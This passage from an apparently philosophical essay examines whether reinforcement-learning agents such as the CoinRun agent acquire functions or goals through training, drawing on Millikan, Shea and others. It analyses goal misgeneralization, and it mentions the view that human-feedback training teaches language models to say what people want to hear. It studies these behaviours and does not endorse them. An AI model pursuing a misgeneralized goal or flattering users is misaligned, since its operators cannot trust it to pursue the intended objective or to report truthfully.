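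Butlin finds all this in supervised learning too, where the feedback is the correct answer to each input. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. If pictures of pandas produce a certain pattern of activity in it, training tends to preserve the weights that link that pattern to the answer "panda", so AlexNet's features have functions. Butlin denies that AlexNet has goals, because its answers don't affect which picture comes next and it can't learn to give an answer for the sake of what follows.

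Reinforcement learning differs because it passes credit back along a sequence of moves. Butlin explains this with Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow from making move a in situation s. After each move, the program shifts the estimate in the direction of

R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, s′ the new situation, a′ the best move there, and γ a discount on later rewards. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and touching the coin brings 10. The estimate for the last move before the coin approaches 10, the estimate for the move before that approaches 9, and the one before that 8.1. A jump that earns nothing in itself therefore becomes more likely because of where it leads. The CoinRun agent learned by a different method, but its critic's estimates did similar work.

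On Butlin's account, a system keeps its goals when its weights are frozen after training, since its moves still result from the same history. But if a second network were trained, by supervised learning, to imitate every move of the CoinRun agent, Butlin would deny that it had a goal, because its behavior would be the same but its history would be different. Its steering component would presumably also have a different function, because training would have preserved it for helping to match the first agent's moves, whether or not they led to coins.

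Butlin admits that the analogy between learning and natural selection is imperfect. He includes learning because it also builds complex adaptations gradually and makes systems achieve results reliably in varied conditions. Every real form of learning also has a function of its own, because natural selection or designers produced it. These are good reasons for grouping training with natural selection instead of with the gas leak. They won't convince someone who thinks that copying is essential, but that person would also have to deny that a habit learned in one lifetime gets a specific function from the rewards it brought.

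### From the whole network to its parts

The defender needs the steering component to have a function, but it may not have one on Shea's theory. Shea assigns stabilized functions to the outputs of a whole system, not to its components, unless a component counts as a system in its own right. The agent's running and jumping could therefore have a function without the steering component having one. Butlin describes combinations of weights as features that training preserves, but he doesn't discuss which combinations qualify.

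The way gradient descent works helps to fill the gap. Training usually aims to lower a number called the loss, which is larger the worse the network's output is. For each weight w, gradient descent sets

w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss L would change if that weight alone changed, and η is a small step size. Every weight therefore changes according to its own effect on the result. Natural selection has no such access to the parts of an animal, which live or die together.

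But the derivative describes what a slightly different weight *would* do, and no network with that weight has run yet. Natural selection works on rivals that existed, and Millikan's definition relies on a contrast with rivals that did worse. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) consider a related difference, that mutations are random while weights move in the direction of lower loss. They call it irrelevant because both cases involve an optimization process that creates a clear sense of a goal. They are probably right, since a trait that spread because it helped would have a function even if something had made helpful mutations more likely. The lack of actual rivals is a more serious difference, and they don't address it.

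In reinforcement learning, the rivals exist at the level of moves. The agent chooses by chance, according to the probabilities that the network computes, so on similar screens it sometimes jumps over an enemy and sometimes runs into it. In the simplest methods, the update to each weight is proportional to

A · ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂w

where π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the move it made, and A is how much better things went than the critic expected. Moves that really happened and turned out worse lose probability to moves that turned out better. AlexNet never tries out rival answers in this way, because the label tells the program directly which answer to favour. So although Butlin treats the two kinds of training alike as sources of function, the case for selection is stronger for the CoinRun agent than for AlexNet.

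Garson's generalized selected-effects theory says that a trait's function is whatever it did that led to its being reproduced *or retained* better than others in a population. His main examples come from the brain, where more connections form during development than will last, and their activity helps determine which ones stay. A synapse has no offspring, but it can outlast its competitors because of what it did. The population requirement excludes cases such as hard rocks outlasting soft ones on a beach, because one rock's survival doesn't affect another's.

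Components of a network do affect one another's prospects. Take a toy network whose answer is the sum of the outputs of two components, a and b. If the correct answer is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − a − b)², then

−∂L/∂a = 1 − a − b

When a and b are both 0, the push to increase a is 1. If b has already grown to 0.9, the push on a is only 0.1. When one component solves a problem early, the push on others to solve it is weaker, which is at least similar to competition.

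Garson's theory also requires some way for components that lose out to disappear. In many training programs, weight decay provides this. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps restoring it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues in which weight decay seems to have removed components this way. A network learning modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, first memorized its training examples but did badly on new ones. It later learned a general method, and the memorizing components then disappeared. Where training includes no such pressure, a useless component can remain, so its presence is little evidence that it ever helped.

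### Functions in language models

Most of the published claims about functions from training concern language models. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a weight configuration's function is determined by its role in minimizing the loss during training. That is close to what the defender wants to say about CoinRun, but it could mean that every configuration has the same function, lowering loss. Elsewhere they say more specifically that a model would predict the words of a physics textbook better if it tracked some physics, so training to predict words could select for tracking things outside the text.

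*The Vector Grounding Problem* distinguishes a language model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of one), from its ultimate function, which is whatever broader task it accomplishes by predicting. The paper argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback is one source of ultimate functions. In this stage of training, people rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, and further training makes highly ranked kinds of answer more likely. According to the paper, this gives the model the function of producing true statements, which it can have even if it often fails to produce them. Goldstein and Levinstein, listing the obvious reasons for scepticism, describe the same stage as teaching models to tell people what they want to hear, so it seems that people can agree that training creates functions and still disagree about what those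 functions are.

Later training may also replace one function with another. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, and the manufacturer then started selling it as a toy and improved it for play by adding colours and moulds. The paper argues that Play-Doh is now a toy, not a wallpaper cleaner that people play with. By the same reasoning, a component that helped predict text in the first stage of training could gain another function if later stages kept and adjusted it for something else. But a new use alone shouldn't be enough to give something a new function, since many things have uses that nobody has optimized them for.

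Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, are less definite about where an AI system's purposes come from. They want to explain how a credit score produced by a program can be *about* a person, and they suggest that the answer depends partly on what the program's states are for. That purpose might come from the designers' intentions, from whatever counts as survival for the system, or from the goals of humans and AI taken together as one system, and they don't choose among these options. For a component, the obvious equivalent of survival is lasting through training, which would lead back to retention. The designers' intentions would instead support the critic's standard.

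Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) tells us even less about components than their earlier work. It defends the thesis that sophisticated language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and it rejects arguments that start from low-level computational details. The thesis is about whole models, so even if it is true, it doesn't tell us whether any part of a model has a function.

The language that a language model uses does meet Millikan's original condition. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) sets out her view that the reproductive history of a word or grammatical form determines its function, whatever it does on a particular occasion. People copy words from one another because speakers and hearers both benefit. The words that a model prints may therefore have proper functions even if nothing inside the network does, whereas the CoinRun agent's moves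 have no comparable source of function.

### Causal roles without functions

A sceptic can accept these facts and still deny that training gives components anything to succeed or fail at. According to the philosopher Robert Cummins, a component's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. To identify functions, we choose a capacity, break it down into simpler activities, and find the parts that perform them. Shea notes that components get functions very easily on this account, because any capacity of a system can be analysed this way.

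Much research on the insides of networks fits Cummins's description. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello using only lists of moves. Researchers trained a second program, called a probe, to read the board from the network's internal activity, and it classified squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. They then changed the activity so that it corresponded to a different board, and the network's predictions changed to match the new board. They learned a good deal about what the activity does in the network without appealing to selection.

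In CoinRun, the steering component contributes as much to the agent's capacity to run past a coin in the middle of the level as to its capacity to reach a coin at the end. A follower of Cummins can analyze either capacity and has no reason to call only one of them the component's function. Saying that the component did what it was for would then mean little more than saying that it did what it does, and the defender's argument would lose its point.

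The defender should reply with Shea's distinction between *how* a system produces a result and *why* it has a mechanism suited to producing it. The causal role explains how, but the explanation of why is historical. It doesn't include running past coins, because that almost never happened in training and never earned a reward. A sceptic can accept this explanation and still decline to treat it as a standard of success. The defender can partly accept that, because Shea also regards his functions as descriptive and doesn't try to derive any obligation from them. History does distinguish some of a component's effects from the others, which is what the defender needs.

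Another rival account bases functions on present selection rather than past selection. Rosa Cao, in the abstract of a talk, describes a proposal on which a trait's functions are what it is under selection pressure to do. The surroundings at a given moment determine the pressure, much as electric charges determine a field, and the proposal extends to learning. This is awkward for the defender if someone moves the coin and leaves training switched on. The agent would immediately be under pressure to go to the coin, so the steering component would have a new function that it was already failing to perform. If training was switched off, it is unclear whether there would be any pressure.

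Shea has two objections to similar forward-looking accounts, which base functions on what *would* be stabilized. First, almost any output would be stabilized in some circumstances, so there would be too many functions. Second, an effect's likely reinforcement in the future can't explain why the system produces it now. The second objection is particularly strong for a network with fixed weights, because its moves depend entirely on training that is already over.

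### Features that persist without having helped

Even if training can give functions to components, it doesn't give one to everything in the trained network. Some features are side effects, as the sound of a heartbeat is a side effect of pumping blood. Others were there before training, which didn't remove them.

One common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z, then outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If z is negative for every training input, the unit outputs 0 throughout training. A small change to its weights would not affect the loss, so the gradient for those weights is 0 and they keep their random starting values, apart from any weight decay. But on a new kind of screen z might be positive, and the unit would then influence the agent's moves for the first time.

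Such a unit has no function in the new setting, so it can't fail to perform one. If it sent the character into a pit, it would be wrong to describe this as a sound component meeting abnormal conditions. The defender's account applies only to behaviour produced by components that training selected for their effects, and some behaviour after a distribution shift may come from other components.

Training can also preserve two features that are useless as a pair, because removing either one alone would make the network worse. Suppose one unit adds 5 to some quantity and a later unit subtracts 5. Removing either would make the result wrong by 5, so both look important. Yet the network would do equally well with neither, and the later unit may have developed only because it cancels a random quirk of the earlier one. In that case, the later unit has the function of correcting the earlier one, which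 has no function itself.

### Measuring what a component contributed

Telling these cases apart requires knowing what a component did during training. Researchers can save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, then remove the component from each copy and measure how much performance drops. The simplest way to remove it is ablation, which sets its output to zero. Replacing the output with its average over the training inputs is often a fairer test, because an output of zero may itself be unusual and disrupt later layers.

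The following formula is only an illustration of how one might use the results, and none of these philosophers has proposed it. Let p(x) be the frequency of input x in training, and let s(x) be the loss that the component saved on x:

s(x) = loss without the component − loss with it

Then the share of the component's total contribution that came from x is

q(x) = p(x) · s(x) / Σ p(x′) · s(x′)

where the sum covers all training inputs x′. With several checkpoints, one adds up the products p(x) · s(x) from all of them before dividing.

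Suppose that a component saves 2.0 units of loss on 1% of inputs and nothing on the rest. Then:

- Contribution from the rare inputs: 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.02
- Contribution from all the others: 0.99 × 0 = 0
- Share of the rare inputs: 0.02 / (0.02 + 0) = 1

The rare inputs make up 1% of training but account for all of the component's contribution. The calculation has the same form as the one for sperm and ova. If s(x) were the probability of success on input x, q(x) would be the probability that x was present, given success.

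Small effects on common inputs can change this result. If the component also lowered the loss by 0.01 on each of the other inputs, they would contribute 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the rare inputs' share would fall to 0.02 / 0.0299, or about 67%. If it instead raised the loss by 0.03 on each of them, its total contribution would be 0.02 − 0.0297 = −0.0097. The component would then do more harm than good overall, so its help on the rare inputs would be a poor explanation of why training kept it. The shares are therefore worth calculating only when the total is positive.

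CoinRun would need two adjustments. The agent's moves determine which screens it sees, so p(x) changes during training and has to be measured again at each checkpoint. Removing a component also changes every later screen in the level, so it makes more sense to treat whole levels as the inputs and measure the reward lost.

Removing the component just once, from the finished network, would be much easier, but it gives weaker evidence of the component's history. It measures the component's present causal role, which would be the same in an identical network produced by a random number generator. It can also miss a component that mattered a great deal earlier in training. Suppose component A reduced the loss by 2.0 early in training, and a second component, B, later came to do the same job. Removing A from an early checkpoint would have raised the loss by 2.0, but removing it from the finished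 network doesn't change the loss, because B takes over. In Nanda's experiment, the components that had once produced all the correct answers were absent from the finished network, so this test would have missed them.

The opposite mistake is also possible. The unit that adds 5 looks valuable in the finished network because removing it alone spoils the result. But at a checkpoint from before the cancelling unit developed, removing the unit that adds 5 would have improved the result.

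Comparing a component across checkpoints requires recognizing it in each one. That is easy for a single unit, which keeps its place in the network, but a circuit or a direction can shift from some units to others during training. A component may also have helped at every checkpoint but lasted for some other reason. To test whether it lasted because it helped, one could restart training twice from the same checkpoint, with weight decay on in both runs and the reward on in only one. If the component lasted with the reward on but faded with it off, the reward had kept it there.

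No one has run these tests on the steering component, which researchers would first have to locate. The argument that it has a function is based on the agent's behaviour. A network with random weights doesn't cross a level full of pits and enemies, but this one did after training. The only plausible explanation for the change seems to be that such moves led to reward, and some part of the network must produce them.

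## Whether training selected for going right or for getting the coin

Training rewarded the steering component's moves because they took the character to the coin, which they did by taking it to the right. In the test levels, the character still goes right but often misses the coin. If training did give the component a function, whether the component is performing it depends on which of these effects training selected for. Millikan worked through a similar question using the mating flights of hoverflies.

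### How a hoverfly catches a female

Male hoverflies of many species hover in one spot for much of the day, which keeps their flight muscles warm, and dart after any female that passes. They react too quickly to check what they are chasing, so they also chase pebbles, distant birds and tiny midges. Millikan takes the details from the biologists Collett and Land, who found that the male turns so that a straight, accelerating flight will meet his target further along its path, instead of flying towards the target itself.

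This works without any measurement of distance because females are so alike. They are all about the same size, so the male first sees them from about 0.7 metres away, and they cruise at about 8 metres per second. His own acceleration is also roughly constant. If the female's image is *a* degrees from the centre of his retina and moving at *v* degrees per second, he will intercept her if he turns by

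a − v/10 ± 180°

For an image at 60° moving at 100° per second, the formula gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130°. Males follow it whether the target is a female, another male, a dried pea or a flying block of wood.

Millikan argues that the male's turning mechanism has the purpose of following two rules. One is the formula, which she calls the proximal rule because it concerns only a spot moving across the retina. The other is the distal rule, "If you see a female, catch it." Nearly all the male's ancestors reached their mates by following the formula, and they had descendants because they reached mates. The male is much better at following the formula, which depends mainly on his own body working properly. Catching a female also depends on the wind, on her having the usual size and speed, and perhaps on her being willing. Catching her can still be a purpose of the mechanism even if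 he often fails, just as fertilizing an egg is a purpose of sperm even though most sperm fail.

She rejects two other candidates. One is the "overkill" rule, which is to chase everything that flies past and takes up about half a degree of the retina. Males follow this rule very reliably, but only the chases that ended with a female produced offspring. When a male chases a bird, the chase is an accidental result of following the formula on purpose.

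Under the "quoverfly" rule, a male follows the formula unless the female's image moves in a certain direction at between 500 and 510 degrees per second, in which case he does nothing. Millikan supposes that no male has ever met a female whose image moved like that, so the rule fits every past success as well as the formula does. She rejects the rule because the exception doesn't help explain those successes, just as a coat's colour doesn't help explain its warmth. She then supposes that males have a blind spot at exactly those speeds, so that the rule also fits everything a healthy male would do. Following the rule still isn't the male's purpose, because doing nothing at those speeds never helped a male reproduce.

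### The same rules in CoinRun

Each of these rules has a counterpart for the CoinRun agent:

| Rule | Hoverfly | CoinRun agent | A purpose, on Millikan's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal | Turn by the formula | Given the screen, make moves that go right and clear obstacles | Yes |
| Distal | Catch the female | Get the coin | Yes |
| Overkill | Chase anything of that apparent size | Get to the right-hand end of every level, wherever the coin is | No |
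| Quoverfly | Use the formula, except at speeds no female has had | Go right, but stop if there is a coin halfway along | No |

On this account, the agent in the test levels performs its proximal function, going right, but often fails to perform its distal one, getting the coin. Running past a coin doesn't show that its goal is to reach the end of the level, any more than chasing a bird shows that a hoverfly's goal is to catch birds. So it isn't obvious that the agent has the wrong goal. Getting the coin is the furthest-reaching purpose in the table and the one the agent's makers intended, but going right is no longer a reliable way to achieve it.

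Another proximal rule, "head for the coin and clear any obstacles", fits the training levels equally well. Millikan's argument against the quoverfly rule doesn't exclude it, because it has no odd exception to remove. But a Normal explanation has to describe how the mechanism actually achieved its successes, and an agent heading for the coin wouldn't run past it in plain view. Millikan notes that male houseflies also catch females, but by tracking them instead of plotting an interception. A coin-seeking agent would differ from the CoinRun agent in the same way, with the same distal purpose but a different proximal one.

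Having a purpose in this sense requires very little. Millikan thinks a hoverfly probably doesn't contain any inner statement of the formula, and she calls purposes that lack one "unexpressed". If getting the coin is an unexpressed purpose of the steering component, it doesn't follow that the agent wants coins or would turn back after missing one.

### Goals read off behaviour

Researchers usually define goals by behaviour, as Shah and colleagues do, so they say the CoinRun agent has the wrong goal. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses the term "behavioral objective" for the goal an agent appears to optimize in its new surroundings. By this standard, the objective of a hoverfly among birds and pebbles is to chase anything of a certain apparent size, which is the overkill rule.

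In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000), Millikan criticizes Dennett for ascribing purposes in a similar way. He holds that a system has beliefs and desires if it is disposed to behave as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would. She asks why anyone should expect this pattern of behaviour to continue, when we only ever see a tiny part of it. Suppose you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks on it look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to show the rest of Stockholm only if you thought the marks came from a map. Similarly, she argues, we expect sensible behaviour to continue because we assume that natural selection, or something it designed, made the system behave sensibly.

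Anyone who had seen the CoinRun agent only in the training levels would have said that it was after the coin, but that pattern didn't continue. Knowing the agent's distal function would have led to the same mistake. Millikan distinguishes between two kinds of prediction. You can predict that a smoke alarm will sound when there is smoke without knowing how it works, but it would be rash to predict that a chess computer will win just because its makers designed it to. To predict its play, you need to know how it was designed to win. For the CoinRun agent, that means knowing its proximal function, which correctly predicts that it will run past the coin and also through an end wall that the researchers have made passable. The behavioural goal "get to the end of the level" fails to predict that it will run through the wall.

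The goal one infers from an agent's behaviour also depends on which goals one considers. When Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a path came from an agent, they used the accessible squares of a small grid as the candidate goals. Such a list can include "be in the top corner" but not "keep moving right". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a further problem, which it calls granularity. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese in a grid might want that particular piece or any cheese, and it might aim to eat the cheese now or to claim it and eat it later. The paper asks how one could distinguish a goal described by the propositions {p₁, …, pₙ} from one described by the same propositions plus another. Extra experiments can settle some of these distinctions, but some propositions will always remain untested. The quoverfly rule raises the same difficulty,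 and someone who looks only at behaviour can't appeal to history to exclude it.

Behavioural definitions are still useful. The CoinRun agent does pursue the wrong goal in the behavioural sense, and anyone thinking of using it should know this. But it doesn't follow that anything in the agent has the function of getting it to the end of the level.

### The rat and the soap

Millikan's theory also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion, that the agent has acquired a wrong purpose of its own. If a rat falls ill within a few hours of eating something, it will later refuse any food that tastes the same. It won't avoid food that only looks the same, or the kind of nesting material it dragged home before falling ill. Millikan infers that rats have a specialized inborn mechanism whose function is to make them follow a rule: if illness follows a meal, never eat anything with that taste again.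 The mechanism's more distal function is to keep rats from eating poison.

Suppose that a rat eats soap and then falls ill. Under the general rule against eating what tastes like something eaten before an illness, the rat now has a more specific rule, "Do not eat what tastes like soap." Following this rule immediately becomes one of the rat's purposes, even if no rat has had that purpose before. This holds even if the soap was harmless and the rat actually had an infection. A rat could likewise acquire the purpose of avoiding corn when it will starve without corn. A learned purpose can therefore be real even if it doesn't serve the purpose behind it, or works against it.

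A learned behavior can also have a purpose even if the animal's ancestors did nothing like it. Millikan's example is a circus poodle that rides a bicycle. The poodle balances on purpose, because it learned to balance the way dogs learn to get their dinner, though it may make the audience laugh only by accident.

In CoinRun, gradient descent corresponds to the rat's learning mechanism. Its general rule is roughly that if a move turned out better than expected, it becomes more probable on similar screens. On the training levels, this produces the more specific rule "On screens like these, go right." If avoiding corn is a real purpose of the rat even while it starves, going right can be a real purpose of the agent even while it misses the coin.

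So far, however, the argument has confirmed only the proximal function. The rat's new purpose is to avoid a taste rather than to starve, and the agent's is to go right rather than to reach the end of the level. To have the wrong goal in a stronger sense, the agent would have to represent that goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* discusses goal misgeneralization under the heading of internally represented goals, though the discussion is also meant to cover agents that don't plan using a model of their surroundings.

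Suppose an agent has an internal state that stands for a place, and it plans a route to whichever place that is. If training made the state stand for the end wall, then on Millikan's theory the state would have the derived function of guiding the agent to the wall, much as a person's intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends. Training would have produced this state only because walls and coins went together, but the agent's goal would still be the wall, so "it has the wrong goal" would be literally true.

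The CoinRun actor is probably not like this, since it kept going after it passed through the wall. The agent that tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory is a better candidate, but a simple tendency to approach anything shaped like a key would explain its behaviour too. One would have to look inside an agent's network to establish that it represents a goal.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish several things people may mean when they say an internal state represents something. The state may only carry information, or the information may also be useful for the system's goals, be in a format that later stages can use, and affect what those stages do. If a probe can read the position of the end wall from one layer of an agent, this shows only that the layer carries the information. Better evidence that the agent uses it would come from altering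 the state, as researchers did with Othello-GPT, and seeing whether the agent set off for a different place.

Even this experiment might not settle exactly what the state represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. If carrying information is enough to represent something, such a cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small element of visual texture all at once.

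### Flies, food and small dark things

Philosophers have argued about this kind of ambiguity for decades, mostly using the example of a frog catching flies. A leopard frog shoots out its tongue when a small dark object moves past at the right distance and speed, and its eye can't tell a fly from a pellet. Where frogs evolved, such objects were flies often enough that the internal state triggering the tongue helped frogs survive. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, traces the problem to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The state was correlated with flies, with food and with small dark moving things, and any of these correlations seems able to explain why the mechanism spread. Natural selection therefore doesn't seem to determine which of them the state represents. The debate continues, and Millikan's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2024 paper called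 *Teleosemantics and the Frogs*.

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Karen Neander explains the two main approaches to deciding what the frog's state represents. Millikan considers what uses the state, which here is the mechanism that moves the tongue. That mechanism benefits the frog when there is something nutritious to catch, so the state means something like "This is food." Neander considers what produces the state. The frog's visual system has the function of responding to certain visible features of insects, so the state represents something small, dark and moving.

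In CoinRun, the critic is the component most like the frog's eye. Its estimate of future reward was high near the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on it. On an approach like Neander's, a high estimate might mean "There is a wall here", which is still true in the test levels, where the coin has been moved. On an approach like Millikan's, it means "Reward is coming soon", which is false in those levels, so the critic is making a mistake.

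Millikan's approach seems to suit the critic better, because training corrected the critic's estimates by comparing them with the reward that followed, and used them to update the actor. Neander's may be more helpful for predicting when the estimate will be high.

Simple states like the frog's may not have a single definite content. The philosopher Karl Bergman accepts this indeterminacy for simple states but not for states that take part in inference. Artiga notes that anyone who accepts indeterminacy in frogs may find it hard to deny it in more complex animals, whose states do seem to have definite contents.

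### Coin, reward or loss

A common way to settle the dispute is to ask what would have happened if the features that occurred together had occurred separately. If small dark objects had been pellets and not flies, frogs would not have evolved to catch them. Frogs would have evolved to detect red triangles if that was what flies had looked like. Flies therefore seem to matter more than dark dots.

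This test can only be a thought experiment with frogs, but Langosco and colleagues ran it in CoinRun. When they put some of the training coins in random places, training produced agents that missed far fewer randomly placed coins. By this test, training in CoinRun selects for getting the coin, and going right matters only where it leads to the coin.

However, the test doesn't single out the coin. According to Artiga, the philosophers Goode and Griffiths objected that if flies had not increased frogs' fitness, frogs would not have evolved to catch them either. By the same reasoning, the frog's state would represent "a fitness-enhancing thing", and so would every other representation in nature, which is absurd. Artiga thinks the test and this objection both rely on a distinction drawn by Elliott Sober and misuse it.

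A similar objection applies to CoinRun. If the game had given a reward for touching enemies, training would have produced an agent that touched enemies. One could conclude that training selected for reward and not for coins. And since gradient descent changes the weights only through the loss, perhaps it selected for a low loss instead.

The steering component took the character to the right, which brought it to the coin, which brought reward. Millikan allows an item to have several functions, each serving the next, so there is no need to choose between the coin and the reward when describing functions. But we learn little about any one component from an effect that all successful components share. We have to mention going right to say what the steering component in particular is for, and the coin to say what this agent is for, as opposed to one trained on another game.

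The loss is a weaker candidate because it doesn't necessarily fall as the agent gets better at playing. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the training program constructs the loss from the latest batch of play so that lowering it makes the better-rewarded moves more probable.

Millikan admits that some vagueness remains. She denies that the frog's state is about a black speck or a shadow crossing the retina, because neither plays a direct part in the process that leads from a flick of the tongue to the next generation of frogs. But she sees no principled way to choose between a fly, nutrition and certain protein molecules, since causal explanations can be more or less abstract. She considers this vagueness "local", meaning that it doesn't spread to the rest of what the animal thinks or does. She also distinguishes it from a lack of evidence, since we may be unable to find out what natural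 selection favoured even when there is a definite answer.

The same reasoning excludes the end wall from the steering component's functions, because the character could have touched the coin and received the reward without the wall. It still leaves several descriptions of what happened at the end of a successful level: the character touched a coin, touched an object with a certain picture on it, or triggered the part of the game's program that adds 10 to the reward. An agent that misses the coin fails under all of them, so the vagueness doesn't matter here.

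What training selected for can matter in other cases. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, the system could learn to give either the correct answer or the answer the engineer would give, and both would do equally well. The two answers differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Training rewarded correct answers because the engineer judged them correct, and the engineer judged them correct because they were. Giving the correct answer and matching the engineer's answer therefore both help explain the system's success, and unlike in CoinRun, the system can later do one without the other.

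### What the training levels left open

The engineer's labels are an example of what the same paper calls goal-environment ambiguity. Let U be the goal used in training, Ũ another goal, and S the set of distributions available for training. The training environment is ambiguous between the two goals if

best policies for U under σ = best policies for Ũ under σ, for every σ in S

where a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. In CoinRun, U might give 10 points for touching the coin, and Ũ 10 points for reaching the end wall. If the coin always lies against the wall, the same ways of playing are best for both, but if it lies halfway along, they aren't.

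Despite this ambiguity, training selected for reaching the coin and not for reaching the wall. Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* helps to explain why. As Artiga describes it, Sober imagines a toy with perforated layers that sort balls by size. The small balls all happen to be red, and when someone shakes the toy, they end up at the bottom. There has been selection *of* red balls, but selection only *for* small ones, because their size got them through the holes. In the training levels, touching the coin corresponds to being small and reaching the wall to being red. The two always went together, but only touching the coin produced the reward.

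The history of training is less informative about why the agent goes right instead of heading for the coin. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on new examples from the training distribution. If the process responds only to that performance, its choice among those models is arbitrary. They found evidence of underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights, did equally well in the usual evaluation but behaved differently in tests designed to probe what they had learned.

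They contrast this with cases in which the training data favour the wrong model. For example, a system for diagnosing skin lesions came to rely on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks could reflect information that wasn't in the picture, so a system that ignored them would have done worse in training. But in CoinRun, an agent that headed for the coin would have earned just as much reward as one that ran to the right.

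Yet the outcome in CoinRun doesn't look arbitrary, since Shah and colleagues found the same failure with a different network and training algorithm. The reward didn't favour running right over heading for the coin, so something else must have. Perhaps running right is easier for such networks to learn.

On Millikan's account, a behavior has a function only if it was selected over competitors that did worse. Going right did better than standing still or falling into pits because it led to the coin, but it did no better than heading for the coin. Training therefore selected for going right as a way of getting the coin, but it didn't select for going right over heading for the coin.

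Distinguishing levels change this. Suppose that a fraction f of the training levels have a misplaced coin, and that an agent running right collects such a coin with probability p. Compared with an ideal coin-seeker, it loses on average

10 · f · (1 − p)

points of reward per level. If f is 0, it loses nothing. If f is 0.02 and p is 0.6, close to the share of coins the standard agent collected in the *CoinRun* experiment, it loses 0.08 points out of a possible 10. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, that many distinguishing levels greatly reduced the failure, so even a difference of less than 1% in reward can be enough for training to favour coin-seeking. It isn't always enough, as the experiments in the cheese maze showed.

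## Where Normal conditions and typical inputs give different verdicts

In the plain version of CoinRun, every training level has its coin at the far end. A test level with the coin halfway along is therefore improbable under the training distribution, and it also lacks the condition that explains the agent's past success. Such levels count as deviant under both the statistical standard and Millikan's, so the experiment can't favour either. Distinguishing the two standards requires a rare situation in which every condition the agent relied on still holds, or a common one in which some such condition is missing.

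### Two mice and one rare level

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained simulated mice to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. In most of the mazes, the cheese was in the top left corner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two such mice train on the same 10,000 mazes, with the cheese in the corner in 9,900 and elsewhere in the other 100. One mouse learns to go to the corner, and the other learns to go to the cheese.

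Both mice then meet a new level with the cheese in the middle of the maze. Levels like this made up 1% of training for each mouse, so as an input the level is equally unusual for both, but on Millikan's standard it is abnormal only for the corner mouse.

Counting past successes hardly separates them. Say that the corner mouse got the cheese in all 9,900 ordinary levels and bumped into it on the way in 10 of the others, while the cheese mouse got it every time. Then P(cheese in the corner | success) is

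- 9,900 / 9,910 = 0.999 for the corner mouse
- 9,900 / 10,000 = 0.99 for the cheese mouse

The explanations of the two mice's successes differ. The corner mouse succeeded because it went to the corner and the cheese was there. We can explain the cheese mouse's successes without mentioning the corner, so its Normal conditions don't include the corner, just as colour wasn't part of the explanation of Millikan's warm coat.

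A statistician who looked inside the mice instead would get the wrong answer. When the cheese is moved, the mouse that seeks cheese has to respond to its new location, so its internal activity will be unusual, while the mouse that ignores cheese won't be disturbed. A detector of unusual internal activity would therefore flag the mouse that is going to succeed and pass the one that is going to fail.

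A better reply is to count successes by type of level. In the 100 levels where the cheese was out of the corner, the corner mouse got it in 10 and the cheese mouse in all 100. These counts distinguish the mice without a theory of function. But someone has to know to sort the levels by the position of the cheese, rather than by the number of walls or the length of the route. And if the cheese had always been in the corner during training, both mice would have had perfect records, although moving the cheese would still show that they worked differently.

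### Common but abnormal, rare but Normal

The mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues also include a case of the opposite kind. Their program placed walls at random, and in about 18% of the levels with cheese in the corner, the walls cut the mouse off from it. Both mice got cheese only when they had a clear route to it, so a clear route is a Normal condition for both. Yet levels without one are far more common than levels with misplaced cheese, and a detector that flagged the rarest 5% of levels would not flag them.

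Suppose that every training maze had a grey floor and a new one has a blue floor, with the cheese in the corner and a clear route to it. Such an input had zero probability in training. If no past success depended on the floor being grey, every Normal condition is present, and both mice should do as well as before.

| Level | Share of training | Normal for the corner mouse? | Normal for the cheese mouse? |
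|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, clear route | Most levels | Yes | Yes |
| Cheese elsewhere, clear route | About 1% | No | Yes |
| Cheese walled off | About 18% | No | No |
| Blue floor, cheese in the corner, clear route | 0 | Yes, if success never depended on the floor | Yes, on the same condition |

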